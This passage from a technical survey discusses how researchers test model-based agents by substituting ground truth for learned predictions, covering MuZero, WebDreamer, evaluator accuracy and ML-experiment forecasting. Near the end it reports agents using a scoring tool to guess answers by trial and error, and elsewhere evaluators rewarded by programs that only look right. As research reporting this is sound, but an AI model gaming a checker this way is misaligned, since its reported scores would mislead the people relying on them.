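|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Policy prior | Encoder, transition model, reward predictor, prior | Better than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout |
| Learned | Uniform | Encoder, transition model, reward predictor | Some success in Cart Pole, complete failure in the other two |
| True | Policy prior | Prior and the encoder it depends on | Improved on the prior far more than the learned model did in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander |
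| True | Uniform | None | Far better than the learned model in Cart Pole, with fewer simulations |

The two searches with a uniform prior use neither a value function nor a learned policy prior, so only the encoder, the transition model and the reward predictor can cause the difference between them. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, those three parts were not good enough for planning from scratch.

However, this comparison tests the model under harder conditions than ordinary play does. The model's predictions are worst for random actions, and a Lunar Lander rollout could last up to 128 steps, although the model was unrolled for only ten in training. That probably explains why the true model helped so much more here than in the experiments of Hamrick and colleagues, whose agents kept their value functions and gained a median of only about 2 points. MuZero's model may be too poor to plan with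 alone but good enough for an agent that looks a few steps ahead and then relies on a value estimate.

The policy prior made up for some of the model's errors. With the true model, a search with a uniform prior quickly caught up with one using the learned prior as the number of simulations grew, because the learned prior mainly saved time. With the learned model, the gap closed much more slowly. He and colleagues proposed that the prior also steers the search towards actions where the model is accurate, because the prior learns to imitate the same behaviour that produced the model's training data.

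To check this, they recorded the paths that the search simulated in Cart Pole and measured the model's error on each. With the policy prior, the search visited the actions that the prior favoured, and the model's error was lower than with a uniform prior, which led the search to try more unusual actions. This directly supports the explanation, but the evidence comes from one simple task and from agents that had completed only 2,000 of their 100,000 training steps.

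The result makes any experiment that removes the policy prior harder to interpret, because the prior can hide model errors as well as the value errors seen in Sokoban. A better prior might also help less than expected if it favours actions that are new to the model.

Planning with the learned model brought so little improvement that the researchers suspect the model helps MuZero mainly by giving the value function and the policy a more powerful representation. Anand and colleagues' results with a search-free agent that learned a five-step model also suggest this. The researchers tested only plain MuZero, and versions with extra training losses might learn better models.

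### How a wrong model can have the lower loss

All three games in that study are deterministic. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) shows why comparing rewards would be unreliable if they were stochastic. It examines a simplified "MuZero loss", the squared difference between the recorded rewards and the rewards the model predicts for the recorded actions.

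In Jiang's first counterexample, an episode lasts two steps. Any first action leads to room A or room C with equal probability. In room A, going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0, and in room C the rewards are reversed. The recorded actions are random. Given those actions, the true model draws a room at random, so half the time it draws the wrong one and its reward prediction is off by 1. Its average squared loss is 1/2. A false model sends the agent to a room B, where either action gives a reward of 1/2. Its prediction is always off by 1/2, so its average squared loss is 1/4.

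Even with infinite data, the false model has a lower loss than the true dynamics. An experimenter who replaced it with the true dynamics would see the loss double and might conclude that the transition model had been fine. But the false model values the best policy, which goes left in A and right in C, at 1/2 point, when that policy earns 1.

Averaging many rollouts before comparing them does not solve the problem, because both models predict an average reward of 1/2 for any fixed sequence of actions. Only a policy that looks at the room before choosing can reveal the difference, so the test has to include policies that react to what they see.

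The second counterexample is deterministic. In the real game, an episode lasts H steps and gives a reward only at the end, 1 point if the last action was left and 0 if it was right. Earlier actions have no effect. The false model keeps track of every action and matches the game except that it predicts 100 points for going right every time. Random play produces that sequence with probability (1/2)ᴴ, or about once in a million episodes for 20 steps. Until then, the false model fits the training data as well as the true one. A planner that searches the false model thoroughly will go right 20 times and score 0 instead of the predicted 100.

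The data cover every real state and action well, and a model trained to predict the next state would need far less data. The loss fails to rule out the false model because that model's hidden state can store history that the real game's state no longer contains. Jiang's examples are worst cases, and their models are trained to predict only rewards, while MuZero also learns to predict values and policies. Jiang adds that the loss may be sound in some structured problems, such as a family of linear control tasks.

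### Replacing a predicted state with an encoded one

The real game can't supply the next hidden state, but the agent's encoder can produce one from the next real screen, as in Hamrick and colleagues' simulator search. Using this state in place of the predicted one assumes that the encoder is reliable on the new screen and that the agent's other components work as well with encoded states as with predicted ones.

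de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, compared the two kinds of state on Mountain Car. Their agents had hidden states of only four or eight numbers, which made them easy to plot in three dimensions. For one successful run, they drew the path of states that the encoder produced from the real observations. They then encoded only the first observation, let the transition model predict the rest from the same actions, and drew that path too. The paths did not overlap, and the predicted one lay in a completely different region. The same thing happened in repeated experiments, because no part of MuZero's loss requires the two to agree.

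The agents could solve the task anyway, so a large distance between the two states is not evidence of a large error. Suppose the value function adds the two numbers in a hidden state. If the encoder gives (3, 1) and the transition model gives (1, 3), the states are far apart but both have a value of 4. A more useful test compares the values and policies that the agent computes from each state with the returns it earns. If the encoded state gives better estimates, the transition model has lost information that matters.

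A change in training can make it more reasonable to treat the re-encoded state as the correct one. de Vries and colleagues trained some agents with a loss that pulls each predicted state towards the encoding of the real observation, and others with a reconstruction loss. Both losses kept the predicted and encoded paths closer together. On Mountain Car, where rewards are sparse, these agents learned faster but reached the same final score. On Cart Pole, neither loss gave a consistent benefit. An experimenter could train agents with such a loss from the start to make this substitution, but the results would then apply to those agents and not to ordinary MuZero.

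The same researchers also varied how often the agent received a real observation, leaving the "blindfolded" agent to act from its own predicted states in between. All the agents still solved Mountain Car when they saw the real state only once every ten steps. Performance fell with longer gaps, except for one agent trained with the pulling loss and four-number states, which coped with gaps of 200 steps. Each of these results comes from a single run. The test needs no assumption about what the hidden numbers mean, because it measures only how long the agent can manage without a correction from the real game.

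### Decoding hidden states into pictures

Experimenters can also decode hidden states into images and compare them with the real game, as Anand and colleagues did on Procgen. The most detailed study of this kind is *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, in which Guei, Ju and colleagues trained MuZero agents together with decoders on 9x9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong.

In the board games, the decoded positions stayed accurate for several predicted steps but were blurred after 20. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as balls, paddles and ghosts blurred or disappeared sooner. Predictions five steps ahead followed the real game fairly well, but longer ones did not, probably because MuZero unrolls its model only five steps in training. Errors were also larger on positions from early in training, which the final agent seldom reached.

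A bad picture doesn't prove that the hidden state is bad. In Breakout, the decoder failed to draw the ball even from the encoder's own state for the current screen, with no prediction involved. The agent still scored about 359, which would be hard to do without tracking the ball. The ball takes up only a few pixels, so leaving it out adds little to the error of a decoder trained to match the whole screen. A good picture is also limited evidence, because it may show details that the value function never uses.

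Training the decoder with the agent also changes the agent. Ms. Pacman scores were 4,529 with the decoder and 3,733 without it, while Breakout scores were 359 with it and 383 without. The researchers judged the overall effect on play to be small. Training the decoder separately on a finished agent prevents it from influencing what the agent learns.

The Gomoku search trees contained hidden states that no real position could match. The search reached them by placing a stone on an occupied point or playing on after a win. The decoded boards for these states were blurry. States beyond the end of the game became more common as the end approached and as the search grew larger, but the value estimates stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end, so these impossible states did little damage.

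Guei and colleagues used these agents to examine why MuZero plays well with an inaccurate model, and traced this partly to the way its search averages values. In Go, averaging the values of 15 or 30 successive predicted states brought them much closer to the values from the encoder's states than single predictions were, probably because some predictions were too high and others too low. In Pong, averaging made no difference, which suggests that the errors were all in the same direction but bounded.

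The paper's theoretical argument assumes that the average error shrinks as the search adds predictions, so it applies only to games where the errors cancel. The scores are roughly consistent with this. More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, where the agent already scored the maximum. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. The paper attributes this to accumulated value errors, though the agents' policy priors also lose influence in a search that long.

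### Why parts from separate agents do not fit together

Swapping in a better transition model or encoder from another agent usually fails as a test, even if both agents are excellent. *R3L* (2024) reports that agents trained with different random seeds or settings develop distinct hidden states, so joining one agent's encoder to another's controller (the layers that turn hidden states into actions) doesn't work without some adjustment. For example, if one agent stores the distance to the nearest ghost in the first number of its hidden state and the other stores it in the second, the controller will read the wrong number even if the borrowed encoder is perfect.

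R3L addresses this by describing each hidden state by its similarity to a fixed set of reference states, called anchors. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. Suppose an agent encodes its two anchors as (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the current screen as (0.6, 0.8). The similarities are 0.6 and 0.8. A second agent has learned the same arrangement turned by 90 degrees, so its anchors are (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and the screen is (−0.8, 0.6). The encodings have changed but the similarities are still 0.6 and 0.8, so a controller that takes only similarities as input can work with either encoder.

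The method assumes that the agents' hidden states differ mainly by changes that preserve angles, and that the experimenter can show both encoders the same situations to use as anchors. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes tests in which a policy trained on a track with one background colour worked with an encoder trained on another, with little or no loss in performance. In the R3L experiments, agents trained on several colours without alignment always failed when the researchers exchanged their parts.

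Encoders also change throughout training. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes how this moves the anchors while the controller is still learning to use them, which makes naive relative representations less stable. It stabilises the anchors with a moving average. The drift also causes problems when experimenters exchange parts between an early and a late copy of the same agent. He and colleagues' test across training checkpoints avoids these problems because the later policy acts in the real game and the earlier model receives only the resulting actions, which have the same meaning in both copies.

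R3L requires agents to use similarities from the start of training. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025) instead estimates a transformation from one agent's hidden states to another's, so its method also works on standard agents that are already trained. The researchers joined encoders and controllers from agents with different seeds, visual variations and tasks. In one comparison, they could not train R3L agents.

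These studies exchanged encoders and controllers, not transition models. A transition model would be harder to transplant because both its input and its output are hidden states. The experimenter would need to translate the host agent's state into the donor's form, and each predicted state back for the host's value function and policy prior. If the score fell, the cause could be either the donor's model or the translation.

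A control experiment can separate the loss caused by the translation from the loss caused by the borrowed part. The experimenter first exchanges the same part between two equally good agents trained on the same task with different seeds. Any loss in that exchange comes mostly from the translation. R3L's tests include such exchanges, with the same background colour and different seeds. If the control exchange loses 5 points and the exchange under test loses 30, the borrowed part probably accounts for most of the difference, provided the translation works as well in the new situation as in the familiar one.

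## Language-model agents that predict the results of their actions

A language-model agent's predictions are easier to replace than MuZero's hidden states because they are text. If the model predicts that clicking a link will open a list of printers, an experimenter can click the link and give the agent the real page instead. Researchers have built such agents for websites, databases and machine-learning experiments, and several studies compare these predictions with real results.

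### One step on a shopping website

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents WebDreamer, a web agent in which a proposer suggests actions, a simulator predicts the result of each one, and an evaluator scores the predicted results. In the main version, one language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, fills all three roles. The proposer acts as a policy prior and the simulator as a transition model. The evaluator replaces both the reward predictor and the value function, because it scores how far the predicted page has brought the agent towards its goal.

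A step on a shopping site goes like this:

1. The proposer reads a screenshot of the page and lists possible actions, such as clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" or typing "Disk" into a text box. The model then drops those that look irrelevant.
2. The simulator writes a short description of what each action would change on the page.
3. The evaluator rates each predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the agent averages several ratings. Ratings of 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, for example, average 0.8.
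4. The agent carries out the action with the highest average on the real site and starts again from the new page.

To look further ahead, the model also proposes an action on the imagined page and predicts its result.

### Replacing the simulator or the evaluator

To replace the simulator with ground truth, the experimenter needs a copy of the website that a program can reset. For each candidate action, the program brings the copy to the agent's current page, performs the action, records the result and restores the copy. The evaluator then rates the real results with its usual instructions.

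Replacing WebDreamer's predictions with real results could change the score for reasons unrelated to accuracy, because its evaluator normally reads a short description, while the real site returns a whole page. An experimenter could avoid this by giving the evaluator short descriptions of the real results. Gu and colleagues used descriptions of this kind to train a smaller simulator, having another model describe the difference between screenshots taken before and after real actions.

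The experimenter can instead replace the evaluator with the task's own checker, the program that tests whether the agent has succeeded. Many checkers give credit only for finished work, so they would score every page the agent reaches partway through a task as 0. Such a checker works best when the agent can complete each candidate before scoring it, as when the candidates are short programs.

Many actions on real websites are irreversible, so an agent can't place an order, create an account or change a privacy setting just to see what happens. Researchers can therefore run the oracle version only in a sandbox, and its results may not carry over to sites where a wrong click has lasting consequences.

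Real outcomes can also leak hidden information, as the game simulator did in Ms. Pacman. If the task is to find the cheapest of three printers, and each price appears only on that printer's own page, an agent that uses the real site as its simulator sees all three prices before taking a step. No predictor could work out those prices from the current page.

Lee and colleagues, whose study of machine-learning agents appeared earlier, prove a general version of this point. A prediction is computed from information the agent already has, so choosing by predicted outcomes can never beat the best possible choice from that information. Actually executing an action adds new evidence. But the theorem compares ideal decision rules, so a real language model may still choose better after writing out a prediction.

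### Simulated and real lookahead on websites

Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with an agent that acts without lookahead and with a tree search that tries actions on the site itself. They tested all three on VisualWebArena, a set of 233 tasks on three self-hosted websites. The tree search backtracks by resetting the sandbox and repeating the actions that led to the earlier page. All three agents used GPT-4o, so the scores reflect models of that time. The last two columns cover only the shopping site.

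| Agent | Tasks solved | Actions per task | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lookahead | 17.6% | 4.5 | 88 |
| WebDreamer | 23.6% | 4.5 | 179 |
| Tree search on the real site | 26.2% | 11.4 | 786 |

With the tree search as the reference agent, WebDreamer recovers 70 per cent of the gap. The remaining 2.6 points don't isolate the effect of wrong predictions, because the tree search can plan several steps deep and backtrack, while WebDreamer looks only one step ahead. The 2.6 points also amount to only six tasks, and their standard error would be about 4 points if the two results were independent.

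Replacing only the simulator gives cleaner evidence. With Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, as its simulator, WebDreamer solved 17.2 per cent of the tasks, no better than acting without lookahead. After Gu and colleagues trained the same model on 3.1 million recorded web interactions, the agent solved 21.9 per cent, and further training on interactions from the test websites raised this to 23.2 per cent. Better predictions therefore helped this agent, although each difference is again a few tasks.

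Gu and colleagues also removed the simulator and had the evaluator score each proposed action directly. On the shopping tasks, this version did slightly better than acting without lookahead but much worse than the full agent. Writing out a prediction helped GPT-4o choose, even though the prediction added no information.

On 100 tasks from live websites, WebDreamer did best with a horizon of one step, and its advantage shrank at two and three. The researchers traced this mainly to the proposer, which suggested plausible actions that were not available on the predicted page. All the imagined futures then looked promising, and the evaluator could hardly distinguish them. An oracle simulator can hide this fault in the proposer, because a click on a missing button fails on the real site.

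### Evaluators with controlled accuracy

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, studied the evaluator separately. Their agents answer questions by writing database queries or short Python programs, without a simulator. The evaluator is asked whether a program is correct, and the program's score is the probability of "Yes".

The researchers compared three planners. Re-ranking writes five complete programs and picks the one with the highest score. Iterative correction revises the best program for up to ten rounds. Tree search builds the program one piece at a time and scores each partial program by completing it in several ways.

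They then replaced the evaluator with an oracle that compares the program's result with the reference solution's. To lower its accuracy, they made it return the true score with probability τ and the inverted score otherwise, a graded oracle like those described earlier. Re-ranking improved steadily as τ rose. Tree search did worse than the other planners when τ was 0.8 or below and overtook them at 0.9. Iterative correction was usually no better than re-ranking until the oracle was always right.

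Tree search needs an accurate evaluator because it depends on many judgements. As a simplified example, suppose a program has five pieces and the search must judge each one correctly. An evaluator with 80 per cent accuracy gets all five right 33 per cent of the time, and one with 90 per cent accuracy does so 59 per cent of the time.

The researchers also approximated an oracle for outcomes by running each program, rejecting those that crashed, and showing the evaluator the real results of the others. The table gives the share of correct answers on two sets of database questions, Spider and Bird. GPT-3.5 is the evaluator in the first two columns of results.

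| Questions and planner | Evaluator sees the program | Evaluator also sees the real result | Perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, re-ranking | 58.3% | 67.0% | 71.0% |
| Spider, iterative correction | 52.7% | 67.5% | 76.0% |
| Spider, tree search | 56.2% | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| Bird, re-ranking | 18.0% | 22.3% | 27.0% |
| Bird, iterative correction | 17.3% | 25.0% | 32.7% |
| Bird, tree search | 14.0% | 22.7% | 29.3% |

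Writing one program with no planning scored 62.3 per cent on Spider and 16.0 on Bird. On Spider, giving tree search the real results of its programs raised its score by 9.8 points, and the perfect evaluator added another 10.2. About half of the gap between ordinary tree search and tree search with the perfect evaluator remained when the agent could see what its programs did. The perfect evaluator uses the reference answer, so its score is an upper limit that no deployed agent could reach.

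Some failures remained even with the perfect evaluator. Re-ranking failed on 29 per cent of the Spider questions, most likely because the proposer had not produced a correct program among the five. On Bird, tree search failed on 25 questions that iterative correction got right. In 12 of them, several partial programs had the same score and the search picked the wrong one, often early on, when it had found no correct program and every score was 0.

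Evaluators can also give high scores to programs that only look right. On a set of school maths problems, the small model that wrote the programs added explanations in ordinary language when asked for corrections. The explanations repeated words from the problem, which raised the evaluator's score, but the programs no longer ran. Iterative correction got 10.2 per cent of the answers right, compared with 39.4 per cent for a single attempt. It got 42.2 per cent right when the evaluator was shown the results of running the programs.

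Real execution took little time here. It shortened tree search with GPT-3.5 on Bird from 405 to 263 seconds per question because it eliminated broken programs early.

### Predicting machine-learning experiments

Real outcomes cost far more when the program trains a machine-learning model, since a single run can take hours. Agents for this work write a program, run it, read the error message or the validation score, and write an improved version. (The validation score comes from a portion of the training data that the program sets aside, while the final grade comes from a hidden test set.)

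Lee and colleagues replaced most of these runs with a learned selector, ForeCritic, which reads two programs and predicts which will do better. They trained it on 5,000 pairs of programs with known test scores. On 12,438 other pairs from the same 26 tasks, it picked the better program 79.4 per cent of the time. General-purpose language models did so between 53 and 62 per cent of the time.

On an overlapping set of pairs, running both programs and comparing their validation scores picks the better one only 72.2 per cent of the time, so a real run is an imperfect predictor of the final grade. ForeCritic scored higher partly because it was trained on test scores from the same tasks, and its accuracy fell to 71.5 per cent on pairs in which both programs were new to it.

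The researchers then put ForeCritic into three existing agents and tested them on ten tasks. AIDE and ML-Master normally run every candidate program, but with a learned selector they ran only the final program and any repairs. ForeAgent already used a language model to choose which programs to run. Jev is a general-purpose selector that is right on 56 per cent of pairs.

| Agent | Mean score, original | With Jev | With ForeCritic | Mean time, original and ForeCritic |
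|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.600 | 0.499 | 0.599 | 3,164 s, 725 s |
| ML-Master | 0.616 | 0.484 | 0.609 | 3,711 s, 497 s |
| ForeAgent | 0.527 | 0.472 | 0.607 | 4,111 s, 884 s |

The experiment in AIDE and ML-Master reverses oracle substitution by replacing real outcomes with predictions. The scores barely changed with the accurate selector and fell with the inaccurate one. But each figure comes from one run per task, and the mean combines different scoring scales, on three of which a lower number is better. The evidence that the agents saved time is much stronger than the evidence that their scores stayed the same.

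*MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model with 4 billion parameters on about 500,000 recorded runs to predict the whole terminal output of a program, including error messages and the validation score. On 1,700 new programs from the 17 training tasks, the model's output matched the real one 77.9 per cent of the time, compared with 41.1 per cent for the best of the larger models prompted to do the same. On three tasks left out of training, the match rate fell to 53.3 per cent. The model predicted all the syntax errors, which are visible in the code, and did worst on programs that ran out of time.

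To measure how much the predictions helped, the researchers ran several search methods from the same 150 points in earlier runs, with and without the predicted output. The scores are average percentiles on public competition leaderboards.

| Search method | Code only | Code and predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| Compare candidates in pairs | 13.0 | 15.4 |
| Revise one candidate repeatedly | 10.4 | 15.3 |
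| Combine candidates into a new program | 14.0 | 20.6 |

The gain was smallest for comparing pairs, the task Lee and colleagues' theorem covers, where the agent only has to pick a winner. An agent that has to repair or rewrite a program can use a predicted error message in ways it couldn't use a preference alone. The main comparison doesn't include a version that gives the methods the real output, so it doesn't show how much the wrong predictions reduce performance.

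The closest comparison with real execution is a search that ran all four candidates at every step, which reached the 41.9th percentile after 8 hours. After 12 hours, the ordinary agent, which runs one candidate per step, reached the 45.4th percentile, and a search that picked the best of four by predicted score reached the 50.2nd. These results can't be ranked directly because the time limits differ. For the same reason, researchers running an oracle experiment have to state whether real runs count against the agent's time. If they don't count, the experiment measures the value of accurate outcomes; otherwise, it measures whether that accuracy justifies the extra time.

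Ko and colleagues also let the agent rely on confident predictions and do real runs only when a prediction was not confident. This cut the time spent on real execution by 30 to 40 per cent. The average percentile changed by −0.9 to +4.7 points, depending on the search method, and most of these changes were within the margin of error. The confident predictions were apparently good enough to replace real runs.

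Predictions can get worse when an agent trains on them, as happened when the robot policies exploited a learned simulator. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose changes to how other language models are trained. Another language model predicted how much each proposal would help, and this prediction served as the reward. The researchers estimated that testing 25,600 proposals for real would have taken about 1.15 million GPU-hours.

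As training changed the proposals, a predictor with a fixed set of past results eventually ranked them worse than chance. Periodically running some of the highest-rated proposals and adding the measured results to the predictor's records corrected this. In real experiments on held-out tasks, the final model's proposals helped more than those of much larger models.

### A checker that the agent can call

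*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on four scientific tasks, such as estimating the distance of galaxies from images or predicting how RNA molecules fold. The agent has to find a specialist model among several and write code to run it. In one experiment, the researchers added a tool that the agent can call at any time to score its current answer against the reference solution. They ran two language models, each in 144 configurations per task, with and without the tool.

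The tool raised the average score of both models on all four tasks. The agents also became much better at estimating how well they had done, but they took longer and cost more. Prompting the agents to check their own work had little effect. Without the tool, only 19 to 22 per cent of runs compared the answer with any reference data, and the tool roughly tripled that share.

This experiment tests the effect of giving agents access to verification. The tool scores an answer after the agent has produced it, but gives the agent no information about what an action would lead to. The agents had no simulator or separate evaluator to replace, so the tool is an added component. A higher score with the tool shows that the agents lacked reliable feedback on their work, but not whether they could predict the results of their actions.

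An agent can also use a tool like this to find the answers by trial and error. One of the tasks has 152 multiple-choice astronomy questions with four options each. An agent could change one answer at a time and check the total score. If the score rises, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. Two changes are enough to find the right option for each question, by elimination if necessary, so about 305 calls would give a perfect score without any knowledge of astronomy. Wiedmann and colleagues looked for this kind of search and found it in 4.4 per cent of the runs. Excluding those runs barely changed the results.

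The astronomy task also shows that true feedback is not always enough. The specialist model for it answers 67 per cent of the questions correctly, while the agent's own language model, asked directly, gets 97 per cent. In the main experiment, 99.8 per cent of the runs used the specialist, and the average score was 69 per cent. The agent could have used the tool to discover that its own answers were better, but the score did not rise substantially when the tool was available. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that the agents may assume a specialist is always better, or may never test the alternative.

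### Changing the planner instead of the simulator

In *MCP-Cosmos*, Ganapavarapu and Patel (2026) tested agents that call external tools, such as search services and databases, through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. The baseline agent, ReAct, calls a tool, reads the real result and decides what to do next. The other six agents, which combine three simulators with two planning methods, use simulated tool results to make a complete plan before carrying it out. The researchers also replaced GPT-OSS-120B with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the planner, the language model that chooses the tool calls.

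| Planner | Measure | ReAct | Best of the six simulating agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Overall score | 36.1 | 44.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Task fulfilment | 46.8 | 38.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Overall score | 56.6 | 52.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Task fulfilment | 66.6 | 51.0 |

ReAct scores higher with both planners on task fulfilment, which measures whether the agent did what the user asked. The overall score also includes the choice of tools and the efficiency of the plan, and simulation raises that score with the weaker planner but lowers it with the stronger one.

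This result doesn't show that the simulations were inaccurate, because only ReAct could correct its mistakes as it went. ReAct sees the real result of every call, while the simulating agents saw none until the plan was fixed, and the experiment left out the step that would have revised the plan. Even using a perfect simulator would not test whether ReAct's advantage comes from recovering after errors, since a plan based on true results would contain few errors.

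ReAct made many more tool calls to gain its advantage. With the stronger planner, it averaged 29.8 calls per task, compared with 1.1 to 7.9 for the simulating agents. Ganapavarapu and Patel add a measure that rewards successful calls and penalises making many calls, and on it the best simulating agent leads ReAct by 61.5 to 52.9. The ranking therefore depends on how heavily tool calls are penalised.

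The study also has only 24 tasks. The paper's token counts imply that the figures for the best simulating agent under the stronger planner cover only 8 of them, while ReAct's cover 23. If the scores cover the same subsets, differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap.

### Poor predictions or poor use of them

An agent with an accurate simulator can still fail if it doesn't use the simulator. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) examines agents that can choose at each step between a real action and a simulated one. Many tended not to simulate even when it would have improved their foresight, and this tendency was stronger in larger or more capable models. When the agents did simulate, it didn't consistently help. They often looked at only one possible future, failed to compare alternatives, or relied on their own reasoning over the simulated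 result.

Ignoring the simulator is not always a mistake, because an agent may do better without it if the simulator is often wrong. To show that the agent is at fault, a test must use simulated results that are known to be right.

Simulators make characteristic errors, particularly about changes that leave no visible trace. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, give the example of an agent that deletes a file. The command may print nothing, but an attempt to read the file many steps later should fail. A simulator that has not kept track of the deletion may invent the file's contents. Their simulator stores such changes explicitly. To test it, they let an agent act inside the simulation and then replayed its actions in the real environment. The actions remained valid more often than those chosen in a conventional simulation. Replay needs no oracle during planning,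 but it detects only errors that led the agent to an invalid action.

Only a few experiments separate how well agents predict results from how well they use them. In Chen and colleagues' database experiments, agents improved when they saw real results, and with tree search they improved by about as much again when given a perfect evaluator. Those agents had no simulator, so the first gain measures the value of seeing real results compared with seeing no results. Gu and colleagues showed that a better simulator helps a web agent, but their comparison with real lookahead also changed the planner. The agents in the astronomy task failed to use true feedback to improve, though that task involved no prediction.

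If a web agent's site can be reset, an experimenter could test which component fails on that agent's tasks. The experimenter would record the proposer's candidate actions on a set of pages, then give the same evaluator either the predicted results of those actions or the real ones. If the real results lead to better choices, the improvement measures the harm done by poor prediction, apart from any gain due to information that the page could not have revealed in advance. If the evaluator has the real results and still picks a bad action when a good one is on the list, the agent is using its information badly. If the list contains no good action, improving the simulator or the evaluator would not help.
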